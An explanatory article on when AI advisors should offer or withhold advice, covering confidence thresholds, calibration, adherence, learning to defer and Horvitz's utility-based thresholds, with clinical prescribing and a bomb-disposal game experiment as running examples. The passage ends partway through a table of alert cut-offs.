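# When an AI advisor should speak up: confidence thresholds, disagreement with the person and the cost of unwanted advice

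## The choice between advising and staying silent

An AI advisor is a system that can recommend an action to a person but leaves the decision to them. Prescribing software, driving aids, chess tutors and assistants built on language models can all work this way. At every decision, the system either offers advice or stays silent, and somebody has to write the rule for choosing between the two. That rule has to account for more than whether the advice is correct, because correct advice doesn't help a person who was already about to do the right thing, and it still takes up their time.

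Suppose a physician in an emergency department is about to order levofloxacin, an antibiotic, at 750 mg a day for an elderly patient with pneumonia. The kidneys clear levofloxacin, and the patient's latest blood test suggests that their kidneys are weak. The drug could build up with daily doses, so a longer gap between doses may be safer. The hospital's software has the patient's age, weight, blood results, allergies and other prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind in Seoul, which checks orders for problems of age, allergy, dose, drug interaction and kidney function and shows a line of text before the physician confirms. Other systems use a pop-up that the physician must click away. The hospital's software could do either or show nothing, but it cannot change the order.

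The physician may have information that the software lacks, which is one reason to leave the decision with them. The patient may have taken the same dose last month without trouble, for example, or the physician may already plan to repeat the blood test tomorrow. A systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, lists both kinds of reason among those that justify overriding a dose alert. Software makers also have a legal reason to leave the decision with the physician, because US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

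### What the advisor has to estimate

In decision theory, the *situation* (or state) is everything that bears on the decision at that moment, and an *action* is one of the options open to the physician. A *policy* maps situations to actions. The AI's policy is what it would do in the physician's place. A person's policy usually gives each action a probability, because people do not always act the same way in the same situation. Suppose that in situations like this one, the physician orders the daily dose 70% of the time, spaces the doses out 20% of the time and picks a different antibiotic 10% of the time.

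The *value* of an action counts both its immediate result and what follows from it. In the standard notation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, p is the probability that situation s′ comes next, V(s′) is the total reward to expect from there on, and the sum runs over all the situations that might come next. V depends on who makes the later decisions, which matters a good deal for advice. A drug that needs daily blood tests may be the best choice for a ward that will do the tests and a poor one for a ward that will not. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, makes the same point about strong moves that need a strong player to follow them up. If the assistant can step in only once, its best choice is the move with the highest value given how the person will play afterwards.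 So the *recommended action*, the one the advisor would tell the person to take, need not be the one the AI would take itself.

The *predicted action* is what the advisor expects the person to do without advice. There is a *disagreement* when it differs from the recommended action. In *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2023), the system advises when the two actions differ and its confidence in the prediction exceeds a threshold.

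Such a threshold means little without *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the prediction comes true. If the software gives the daily dose an 80% probability in each of a hundred orders, physicians should choose it in about eighty of them. Designers cannot assume that a system is calibrated. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, warned the veterinary radiologists in their study that the AI's confidence scores might not correspond to real frequencies. Good calibration about one event also does not carry over to another. A system could predict a physician's habits very well and still be badly wrong about which dose is better for the patient.

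The last quantity is *adherence*, the probability that the person follows a piece of advice. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let adherence vary with the situation and the advice, and they assume that a person who rejects the advice chooses among their other options in the same proportions as before. If the software recommends spacing out the doses and adherence is 60%, the physician spaces the doses 60% of the time, gives the daily dose 35% of the time and uses the other antibiotic 5% of the time, which keeps the seven-to-one ratio between the last two. The advice changes only 40 cases in 100, because in another 20 the physician would have spaced the doses anyway.

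*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes clinicians who adapted the advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. A physician warned about levofloxacin might keep the daily schedule, halve the dose and order another blood test, a plan that differs from both their original intention and the software's recommendation.

### Four arrangements that look alike

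With *advice on request*, the software gives an opinion only when the physician asks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a language-model tool for clinics in Kenya whose first version worked this way. Clinicians clicked a button and chose what they wanted feedback on. This avoids unrequested interruptions, but a physician has to suspect a problem before asking about it, and some of the worst errors are in decisions the person feels sure about.

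*Constant advising* means giving a recommendation at every decision. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, call it the current practice, both in deployed systems and in earlier research. It is simple to build, since nobody has to work out when advice will help. The system is also never silent, so people don't have to wonder what its silence means. But they must judge every recommendation and catch the bad ones, and Noti and Chen point to a large literature showing that people do this poorly. They also suspect that people come to discount advice that is always there.

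*Selective advising* gives advice on some decisions and withholds it on the rest. This moves part of the monitoring from the person to the system, which now has to estimate how the person would do alone. The assistant proposed in *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) relies on that estimate. At each step, it weighs the likely improvement against the risk that the person loses interest in the advice or switches the assistant off. However, the person cannot see when the estimate is wrong. They may also take silence as advice. In the formal model of *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), withholding advice amounts to recommending the person's own initial judgment. A physician may well read silence the same way, even if the software was silent only because a blood result had not arrived.

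An AI advisor can also ask whether the person wants help, an option between staying silent and helping directly. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) treats the three as separate choices. Asking lets the person decline, but it still interrupts them.

*Learning to defer* is a different kind of thing, because it settles who makes the decision. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term for a system in which the model's answer stands unless the model outputs PASS, and then a human decides. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor sounds prudent. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, though, the model should keep them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the exact condition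 for the case where every error costs the same. The system should hand case x to the expert if

P(expert is right | x) ≥ max P(Y = y | x),

where Y is the true answer and the maximum runs over the possible answers y. In words, the expert decides when their chance of being right is at least as high as that of the best available model answer. The field is still active. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let the left-hand side change over time, since a radiologist late in a shift may be less reliable than the same radiologist in the morning.

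This condition for when software should decide does not work as a condition for when an advisor should speak. Suppose that for a certain kind of order the software finds the right dose 90% of the time and the physician 85% of the time. Under learning to defer, the software decides all of these cases. An advisor following the same condition would speak up on every order, but in at least 75% of them both already have the right dose and the advice adds nothing. In the rest, the advice helps only if the software is right and the physician listens. Mozannar and Sontag describe AI-assisted decision making as the reverse of their setting, because in that setup the expert accepts or rejects what the model proposes.

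The word "defer" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In Chen and colleagues' model, it means that the advisor stays silent and the person makes a decision that was already theirs, whereas in learning to defer it means that the machine hands over a decision it would otherwise have made. A machine can also take over a person's decisions, as in the chess study, where the formal model lets the assistant override a limited number of the player's moves. This is equivalent to advice that the player always follows, so the model's conclusions apply to ordinary advice only to the extent that people follow it.

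### Before or after the person has chosen

An advisor that speaks before the person has chosen must predict the choice, as Li and colleagues' system does. If the person drafts a choice first, the advisor only has to compare the draft with its own recommendation to find a disagreement, for example when the order on the screen reads "daily" and the recommendation is every second day. In Noti and Chen's design, the person enters an estimate, and the system shows the algorithm's estimate only when the algorithm's is likely to be the more accurate of the two. Even with the person's draft, the system must still predict which estimate is more accurate.

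Early advice reaches the physician while every option is still open, and nobody has to answer the same question twice. But the software has to predict what the physician will do, so it may warn one who was already going to space the doses, or stay silent because it wrongly expected them to. Early advice can also cause anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one saw first. A physician who reads a recommended dose before thinking about the patient may never form a separate view, which would have included information missing from the record.

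Late advice lets people form their own view first, but it arrives when the work feels finished. Fogliato and colleagues collect psychological reasons why this makes the advice harder to act on. Reopening a completed judgment takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption, and sunk costs and confirmation bias make people reluctant to revise. People who reverse a decision also tend to regret it more, even when the reversal improved the result. By the time advice arrives, the person may also have acted on the decision. Korom and colleagues report that when AI Consult gave feedback only as the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, the clinician had often explained the plan already and found it uncomfortable to take back.

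Prescribing suits an advisor that waits to see the person's choice before speaking, because stating the choice takes no extra work. The physician has to enter the order anyway, and the software can see it before the physician confirms it and anyone acts on it. In driving, turning the wheel is both the choice and the act, so an advisor in a car has to predict the driver's choice to speak in time.

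### Four outcomes

Speaking or staying silent can turn out in four ways, depending on what the person would have done alone.

| | The advisor speaks | The advisor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own choice would have been worse than the recommended one | Useful advice, if the person follows it: the physician spaces out the doses | A missed error: the drug builds up |
| The person's own choice would have been as good or better | Needless advice if the person would have done the same thing, harmful advice if it talks them out of something better | Rightly withheld advice: the physician gets on with the work |

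The left-hand column needs a further split because the person still has to respond. Park and colleagues classify each case by the quality of both the alert and the physician's response. A good alert that improves the order is a successful alert, and wrongly ignoring a good alert is nonadherence. Ignoring a bad alert is a justifiable override, while responding wrongly to it is an unintended adverse consequence.

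Sorting real cases into these categories is laborious because someone must judge what was right for the particular patient. In Seoul, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse made that judgment by reviewing the medical records. A log of clicks would have misled them, because some physicians dropped an order after an alert and later entered the same order again. Park and colleagues count the re-entry as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

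Other fields have their own names for the same boxes. *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark for language-model assistants that act unprompted, measures a false detection rate and a missed need rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies signal-detection theory to the question of when a language model should act. Speaking up about a real error then counts as a hit, speaking up about a sound choice counts as a false alarm, and two numbers summarise an advisor:

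d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

H is the share of errors on which the advisor speaks, FA is the share of sound choices on which it speaks, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the advisor tells errors from sound choices, and the criterion c measures how reluctant it is to speak.

An invented example shows why an advisor's ability to tell errors from correct decisions (d′) and its threshold for speaking (c) need separate measures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 medication orders contain a dose error, and software flags 84% of the errors and 16% of the correct orders. Its d′ is about 2 and its c is 0. It gives 42 useful alerts and 152 needless ones, and it misses 8 errors. Raising the threshold so that the software flags 50% of the errors and 2.3% of the correct orders leaves d′ at about 2 but increases c to about 1. The software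 then gives 25 useful alerts and 22 needless ones, and it misses 25 errors. Physicians receive 130 fewer needless alerts, but 17 more errors get through.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless alert, which d′ and c don't measure. For this reason, *PRISM* (2026), a framework for assistants that offer help unprompted, treats the choice to speak as one between errors that do unequal harm. Clinicians seem to think similarly. "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable," one told interviewers for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. By that standard, the lower threshold may be right for an antibiotic that builds up in patients with weak kidneys. It is harder to defend for lactulose syrup, a laxative, which also set off dose alerts in Seoul.

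## A rule that compares the person's predicted action with the AI's recommendation

Li and colleagues built their advisor for a simple game about bomb disposal. The player is on a rescue team that has to deal with twelve bombs before time runs out. For each bomb, the player sees its type, the distance to teammates and the time left, then chooses to work alone or call teammates for help. On the hardest bombs, working alone earns the team 10 points and calling for help earns 30. But teammates take longer to arrive the further away they are, and the screen does not show how much time a call will take, so players have to learn this from experience. Someone who looks only at the points may keep calling for help and run out of time with several bombs left.

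To catch mistakes like this before the player makes them, the advisor compares the action it predicts the player will take with the one it would recommend.

### The rule, step by step

The recommended action comes from an "expert policy", which Li and colleagues produced by training a software agent on the game with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. In a given situation, the expert policy recommends the same action whoever is playing.

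The predicted action comes from a separate model of the individual player, a *Bayesian network*. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. An arrow from distance to action means the player's choices seem to depend on distance, and if no arrow runs from time to action, the player seems to be ignoring time. Li and colleagues call the network a theory-of-mind model, after psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

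The system learns the network while the person plays. After each round, it stores the situation and the player's action and adjusts the probabilities. Once it has stored more than a set number of rounds, it searches for the pattern of arrows that best fits those rounds. If the pattern has changed, the system discards the old probabilities and estimates new ones from the recent rounds. Li and colleagues describe this as a moving window, but their pseudo-code empties the memory after each search, so the system uses consecutive, separate blocks of rounds. With a short window, the network can keep up with a player who is still learning, but it has very little data to learn from.

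During the same search, the system resets its confidence threshold to the value that gives the highest prediction accuracy on the stored rounds. The threshold therefore applies only to confidence that the player will do what the network predicts. It doesn't account for the harm done by a mistake or the downside of sending a message, as a threshold based on those consequences would.

The test itself fits on one line. The advisor speaks if

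â ≠ a* and P(â | s) > τ,

where â is the predicted action in situation s, a* is the expert policy's action and τ is the threshold. Suppose that little time is left, the teammates are far away and the next bomb is a hard one. The expert policy would work alone. This player has called for help with nearly every hard bomb so far, and the network gives another call a probability of 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the player gets a message. If the network had given the call only 70%, the advisor would have stayed silent, even though a mistake was still more likely than not.

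The message contains a recommendation and a reason. To find the reason, the system changes one feature at a time, in small steps, until the expert policy switches to the other action. The fewer steps this takes, the more that feature matters. The system then picks the most important feature that the player seems to overlook, judging by the arrows in the player's network, and puts it into a ready-made sentence. In this example, a pop-up that the player can ignore would suggest working alone because calling for help may use up too much time.

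Finally, the system adds the player's actual choice to its data, whether or not it sent a message. A player who follows a message without understanding it looks the same in the data as one who has learned to watch the clock. The network may then start to predict that the player will choose the expert's action, and the advisor will stop sending messages while the player still needs help.

### From software students to human players

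The core of this rule is ten years older than the bomb game. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had one software agent teach another to play a game, with a cap on how many times the teacher could give advice. Their main reason for the cap was that they hoped to teach people eventually, and people have limited patience and attention. They compared four ways of spending the budget:

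- *Early advising* uses it all up in the first situations the student meets.
- *Importance advising* saves it for situations where the choice of action matters.
- *Mistake correcting* has the student announce its intended action, and the teacher objects if the situation is important and the action differs from its own.
- *Predictive advising* works like mistake correcting, except that the teacher predicts the student's action from past behaviour.

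They measure importance as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the values of the best and worst actions open to the student, as the teacher estimates them. If every move leads to about the same score, the gap is close to zero and advice would be wasted. The teacher speaks only when the gap reaches a threshold t.

Mistake correcting needs a student that announces every move, and *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this communication burden as the reason for predicting moves instead. How well that works depends on how accurate the predictions are. In the arcade game Pac-Man, Torrey and Taylor's teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in a single good game. With one kind of student, the teacher's predictions were right 79% of the time, and predictive advising did as well as mistake correcting.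 When the student represented the game very differently from the teacher, accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. Predictive advising also lost its advantage in a simpler task, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill and accuracy was between 44% and 59%, against 33% for random guessing.

With a more capable Pac-Man student, predictive advising did worse than mistake correcting even though the teacher predicted 86% of moves correctly. Torrey and Taylor's explanation is that the weaker student benefited from advice at almost any moment, so bad timing mattered less for it. They also ran into the problem that Li and colleagues' window has to deal with, which is that a predictor needs plenty of data but a learner's old moves are a poor guide to its next ones.

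Li and colleagues keep the prediction and the comparison with the expert but replace Torrey and Taylor's importance test with a confidence test. As a result, a disagreement that would lose the player a few points triggers a message as readily as one that would ruin the game. The weakness of Torrey and Taylor's teacher is that it acts on its best guess about the student's next move, however uncertain. An advisor could apply both tests, and probably should if people's attention is scarce.

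Another difference that matters for both rules is that people can refuse advice, whereas Torrey and Taylor's software students always took the advised action. In *Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues (2014) adapted the algorithms for human students and report that the new versions improved people's learning in Pac-Man.

### The bomb-disposal experiment

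Li and colleagues recruited 247 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They analysed 214 of them, after removing those who did not finish or who failed attention checks. Each person played 12 games, of which the first three were practice. Li and colleagues assigned the players at random to four groups:

- The *full system* group received advice according to the rule, with an explanation aimed at whatever the player seemed to overlook.
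- The *random timing* group received the expert's recommendation in randomly chosen rounds, with an explanation based on the feature that mattered most to the expert policy.
- The *tips* group received general hints about strategy, based on what they had done in the previous round, but no recommendation for the current one.
- The *no advice* group played alone.

The random-timing group received advice in 9.5% of rounds, to match the full system. With nine scored games of at most 12 rounds each, that comes to about ten messages per player.

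The network predicted 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 75.5% for the best standard machine-learning method that Li and colleagues tried. They attribute the difference mainly to personalisation, since their network keeps learning from the player's own earlier rounds. They measured accuracy only in the no-advice group, which keeps the effects of advice out of the comparison. But an advisor in use has to predict people who have been receiving its messages, and they did not measure accuracy for such people.

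The full-system group scored higher than each of the other three groups (p < .05 in each case). The overall difference between groups was statistically significant, F(3, 210) = 3.34, p = .02. That F value corresponds to group membership accounting for about 5% of the variation in players' average scores, which is a modest effect. Li and colleagues don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons, so the individual comparisons are less certain than the overall result.

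It is hard to tell whether the timing or the explanations produced the higher scores, because the full system tailored both to the player, while the random-timing version tailored neither. Messages may have helped because they arrived just before a mistake. Or players may have learned more from hearing about a factor they had overlooked, in which case the same explanations would have worked just as well at random moments. Separating the two effects would take one group with the rule's timing and generic explanations, and another with random timing and personal explanations.

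The experiment also had no group that received advice in every round. The game had two buttons and a good expert policy, so players who always saw the right answer might have scored highest. They might also have found the messages irritating, but Li and colleagues did not measure irritation in any group, and ten messages per player may be too few to cause much.

Li and colleagues' two measures of compliance also need careful interpretation. *Short-term compliance* is the share of messages after which the player took the recommended action. It was 86.9% with the full system and 90.1% with random timing. It includes cases where the player would have taken that action anyway, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is why random timing scored higher.

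*Long-term compliance* is the share of messages after which the factor named in the explanation appeared in the player's network. It was much higher with the full system (48.1%) than with random-timing messages (22.7%). However, the full system chose factors that were missing from the network, while the random-timing messages could name a factor the player already considered, which made a new arrow less likely. Some arrows may also appear or disappear by chance when the system relearns a network from a few rounds. Data from the no-advice group could show how often that happens, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

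### What the rule does in a thousand rounds

An invented example shows how many messages such a rule would send and how many would be useful. Suppose a person plays 1,000 rounds with two options each and would choose the expert's action in 80% of them without advice. Assume also that the expert is always right and that the rule has no confidence threshold. The predictor is assumed to be 86.4% accurate whether or not the person would agree with the expert. Only the 86.4% figure comes from the experiment.

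The person would make a mistake in 200 rounds. The predictor correctly predicts 86.4% of these mistakes, which gives about 173 warranted messages and 27 misses. In the other 800 rounds, the person would choose correctly, but the predictor wrongly predicts a mistake in 13.6% of them. That adds about 109 redundant messages, which recommend what the person was about to do anyway. In total, the person receives about 282 messages, and nearly four in ten are redundant.

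The table compares this with other assumptions and other ways of giving advice.

| | Warranted messages | Redundant messages | Missed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, as above | 173 | 109 | 27 |
| The rule, with a person who agrees with the expert in 95% of rounds | 43 | 129 | 7 |
| The rule, with a predictor that is 95% accurate when the person would agree and 52% accurate when they would not | 104 | 40 | 96 |
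| 282 messages at random | 56 | 226 | 144 |
| Advice in every round | 200 | 800 | 0 |

The rule does far better than random timing with the same number of messages. But the same predictor works much less well for a skilled person. If someone agrees with the expert in 95% of rounds, three-quarters of the messages are redundant, because the person makes few mistakes and the predictor has many chances to predict one wrongly.

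The third row of the table is more worrying because the misses rise from 27 to 96 while overall accuracy stays at exactly 86.4%. A predictor that always expected the person to agree with the expert would be 80% accurate here, but an AI using it would never send a message. The rule depends on accuracy in the rounds where people go wrong, which Li and colleagues do not report separately.

In this example, if everyone ignored every message, short-term compliance would be 80% with random timing, because people agree with the expert that often anyway. It would be 39% under the rule, because that is the share of its messages that are redundant. Under these assumptions, the 90.1% compliance with random timing means that messages changed about half of the mistakes they addressed, while the 86.9% under the rule means that they changed nearly four-fifths. The rule's advice could therefore be more effective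 despite its lower compliance figure, although the real numbers depend on how often players agreed with the expert.

Redundant messages may make people less likely to follow later advice. In their simulation, Steyvers and Mayer assume that each redundant message cuts the probability that the person follows the next piece of advice by 30%, so two in a row lower it from 100% to 49%. A message that prevents a mistake raises it again. If people behave at all like this, the 109 redundant messages also make the 173 warranted ones less effective.

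### Does the timing itself help?

Experiments with software agents can test timing more directly, because researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks with different advice. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), one language model advises another that is trying to repair software. With DeepSeek V3 doing the repairs, the success rate was 19.8% without advice, 23.9% with advice at regular intervals and 27.0% with a monitor deciding when to call in the advisor. The monitor also beat regular advice with two other models, but by only 0.5 and 2.1 percentage points. Timing seems to help here, though with one of the models nearly all of the gain came from having a good advisor, whatever the timing.

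*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) reports less benefit from careful timing. In its experiments, a program learning simple navigation tasks could ask a language model for advice. The program did worse when it asked at every step than when it never asked, because poor advice kept overriding a policy that was improving on its own. On one of two tasks, a controller that asked only when it estimated that the benefit would justify the request did better than no advice, and it made about 80 requests instead of 3,400. But when Shihab and colleagues held the number of requests fixed, the controller beat random timing in only one case and never did measurably better than making all the requests early on, so most of the benefit came from asking rarely. Li and colleagues had a random-timing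 group but no early-advice group, so their experiment cannot rule out that ten messages at the start would have worked as well.

Good predictions can even go along with worse results. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict when a language-model agent was about to fail. Given one failing run and one successful run, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic expected failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of question-answering tasks, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with a simple formula:

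change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

where p is how often the agent fails without help, r is the share of those failures that intervention rescues and d is the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to be worthwhile. It failed 89% of the time, and intervention did help a little.

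This danger is smaller for Li and colleagues' rule because their messages name an action. When the network wrongly predicts a mistake, the message recommends what the player was already going to do. This wastes the player's attention but cannot mislead them as long as the expert policy is right. In a game with two buttons, a warning that only said a mistake was likely would be much worse, because it would push players who were right towards the wrong button.

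In tasks with many steps, a correctly predicted mistake may not need a message either. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes agents that recover from errors without outside help. In one example, an agent has already worked out which of two products meets the requirements but keeps switching between their pages. It may recover if it continues. Someone drafting a document can also correct a mistake later, unlike a player who has pressed the wrong button in the bomb game.

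*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), a later system for people, again considers how much a mistake matters. It coaches teams whose members cannot see everything or talk to each other. The coach infers where each member is heading, estimates the team's score if they carry on, and compares this with the score under the best shared plan. It interrupts only if the difference exceeds the penalty for interrupting plus a safety margin. In a task about carrying boxes to a truck, that meant an expected saving of more than six time steps. Seo and colleagues tested the coach with 60 people, each paired with a robot teammate, and coached half of them. Even with the time lost to interruptions subtracted, the coached teams averaged 90.8 points, compared with 78.6 for the uncoached teams. The coach stepped in about four times on average. Participants rated it 3.8 out of 5 in that task and 3.3 in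 a harder one about flood rescue, and one person complained that a suggestion had come a bit late and wasted a few moves. Because the other half received no coaching, the trial shows that the coach helped but not how much of the benefit came from when it chose to interrupt.

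## What the confidence threshold measures and where to set it

An advisor that speaks only when it is "80% confident" could be confident about what the person will do or about whether its advice is right. Li and colleagues' rule uses the first kind of confidence. It doesn't estimate the probability that the advice is right, because it treats the expert policy's action as correct in every round.

That may be good enough for a game with a well-trained expert policy, but not for a hospital. Suppose the software gives a 95% probability that the physician will order levofloxacin daily. Because the patient's last blood test is four days old, the software gives only a 40% probability that spacing out the doses is best, 35% that the daily dose is best and 25% that a different antibiotic is best. It recommends spacing out the doses because that option has the highest probability. The recommendation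 differs from the predicted order, and the prediction's probability is well above 80%, so the rule sends an alert. If physicians always followed such alerts, about 38 orders in 100 would change for the better and 33 for the worse.

Now suppose a fresh blood test makes the software 95% sure that spacing out the doses is best, with the other 5% on the daily dose. This time it gives only a 60% probability that the physician will order the daily dose and 40% that they will space the doses out. The rule stays silent, although an alert would have corrected 57 orders in 100 and spoiled only 3. (Both examples assume that the physician's choice says nothing about which plan is best, which is wrong if the physician knows something that the software doesn't.)

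What matters for speaking is the probability that the person's own choice would be worse than the recommended one:

P(mistake | s) = Σ P(a | s) × P(a* is better than a | s, a),

where a* is the recommended action and the sum runs over the other actions a that the person might take. The first factor is confidence about the person and the second is confidence about the advice. If either is close to zero for every action, there is little reason to speak.

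A high chance that the person will accept advice doesn't mean that they need it. *PRISM* estimates need and acceptance separately. A version that used only the acceptance estimate had a false-alarm rate of 62.5%, compared with 22.9% for the full system. The paper's explanation is that people often accept helpful suggestions even when they are badly timed.

### Deriving the threshold from the consequences

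Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a threshold from the benefits and harms of acting. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that worked inside Outlook email. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If LookOut acted, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment as well as it could, and the user could then correct it.

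The user either has the goal of scheduling something or does not, and the system either acts or does not. Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a utility between 0 and 1. Suppose they are as follows:

| | The user has the goal | The user does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The system does nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are

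- acting: p · u(act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(act, no goal)
- doing nothing: p · u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(no act, no goal).

Acting is better when

p · [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)] > (1 − p) · [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)].

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, B. The bracket on the right is the cost of acting when they don't, C. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

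p* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / ([u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)]) = C / (C + B).

With the utilities in the table, C is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and B is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so p* = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. At that probability, both options have an expected utility of 0.825. LookOut should therefore open the calendar if the chance that the user wants it is above one in four, even if they probably don't. The threshold is this low because, in this example, failing to help is three times as bad as helping needlessly. It depends only on the ratio of C to B, so doubling both would not change it.

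Horvitz points out that the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone who is concentrating. If that lowers u(act, no goal) from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.5. Missing help is worse for a user in a hurry, and if that lowers u(no act, goal) from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.2. A bigger screen also lowers the threshold, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at.

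### From wanting a calendar to making a mistake

We can apply this formula to an advisor by replacing "the user has the goal" with "the person is about to make a mistake", meaning that they are about to choose something worse than the recommended action. Then B is what the person gains from hearing about the mistake, C is what they lose from advice they didn't need, and p is the probability of a mistake, from the formula above.

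The calendar example doesn't carry over perfectly to advice, because an unwanted calendar is only a nuisance, while unneeded advice can talk someone out of a good decision. Suppose this happens to one in five of the people who were going to choose well, and the harm each time is 0.6. Then C rises from 0.2 to 0.32, and the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.35. B needs a similar correction if people ignore some of the advice.

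Silence may also do less harm than it seems to if the advisor can still speak later. For example, software can stay silent while a physician types an order, then warn them before they confirm it. If that option raises the utility of silence before a mistake from 0.3 to 0.6, the threshold for speaking right away rises to 0.4. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) include this option in the value of silence in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that act without being asked. They add that a fixed threshold on the probability of need may not be optimal, because two users can be equally likely to need help while the assistant has a good suggestion for one and a poor or risky one for the other.

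### Asking first

LookOut had a middle option, which was to ask whether the user wanted help. Horvitz adds a utility for asking someone who has the goal and another for asking someone who does not. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one. Suppose the two utilities are 0.7 and 0.95. The same calculation as before, applied to each pair of neighbouring options, now gives two thresholds:

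- between silence and asking: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 0.11
- between asking and acting: 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43.

The system should stay silent when its confidence is below 11%, ask between 11% and 43%, and act above 43%. With the old threshold of 25%, it would have stayed silent in some of the cases where it now asks and acted in the others. Asking is only worthwhile if an unwanted question does little harm. If such a question lowers the utility to 0.85 instead of 0.95, asking is never the best option, and the system should go back to the single threshold.

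In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character spoke to the user. Above the upper threshold, it announced that it had prepared a calendar view or a tentative appointment. Between the thresholds, it asked whether the user wanted help, and the user could answer out loud with "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly choosing utilities. Someone who sets a single threshold of 80%, for example, is treating an unwanted action as four times as bad as a missed chance to help.

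Horvitz also found that people wanted time to read a message before any help arrived, and more time for longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to message length. The probability that someone wants help does not indicate how soon they want it.

Tang and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected improvement in later decisions minus the burden of answering. With the utilities in the table and a 25% chance that the user has the goal, a reliable answer would raise the expected utility from 0.825 to 0.975. At a 2% chance, it would raise it only from 0.986 to 0.998, so even a minor interruption would outweigh the benefit. Information is most valuable at the threshold, where the choice between acting and staying silent is closest. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into language-model agents that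 must decide whether to ask the user for details. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did as well as or better than the best thresholds they had tuned by hand for each task.

*PRISM* similarly limits its own computation, running a slower round of reasoning only when its estimate is within 0.1 of the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. Its false-alarm rate was 21.2%, compared with 28.9% when it never used slow reasoning and 24.8% when it always did.

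### The most accurate cut-off can be the more costly one

Li and colleagues chose their threshold for prediction accuracy, which weights every wrong prediction equally, whatever harm it does. For an advisor that predicts mistakes, this means assuming that a needless message is as bad as a missed mistake, so C equals B and the threshold is 0.5.

Suppose the software sorts 1,000 orders into three groups. The chance of a mistake is 5% for each of 600 orders, 35% for each of 300 and 70% for each of 100. As before, a missed mistake is three times as bad as a needless alert. The table gives the total harm, with each needless alert counted as one unit.

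| | Cut-off at 50% | Cut-off at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 400 |
| Mistakes caught | 70 | 175 |
| Needless alerts | 30 | 225 |
| Mistakes missed | 135 | 30 |
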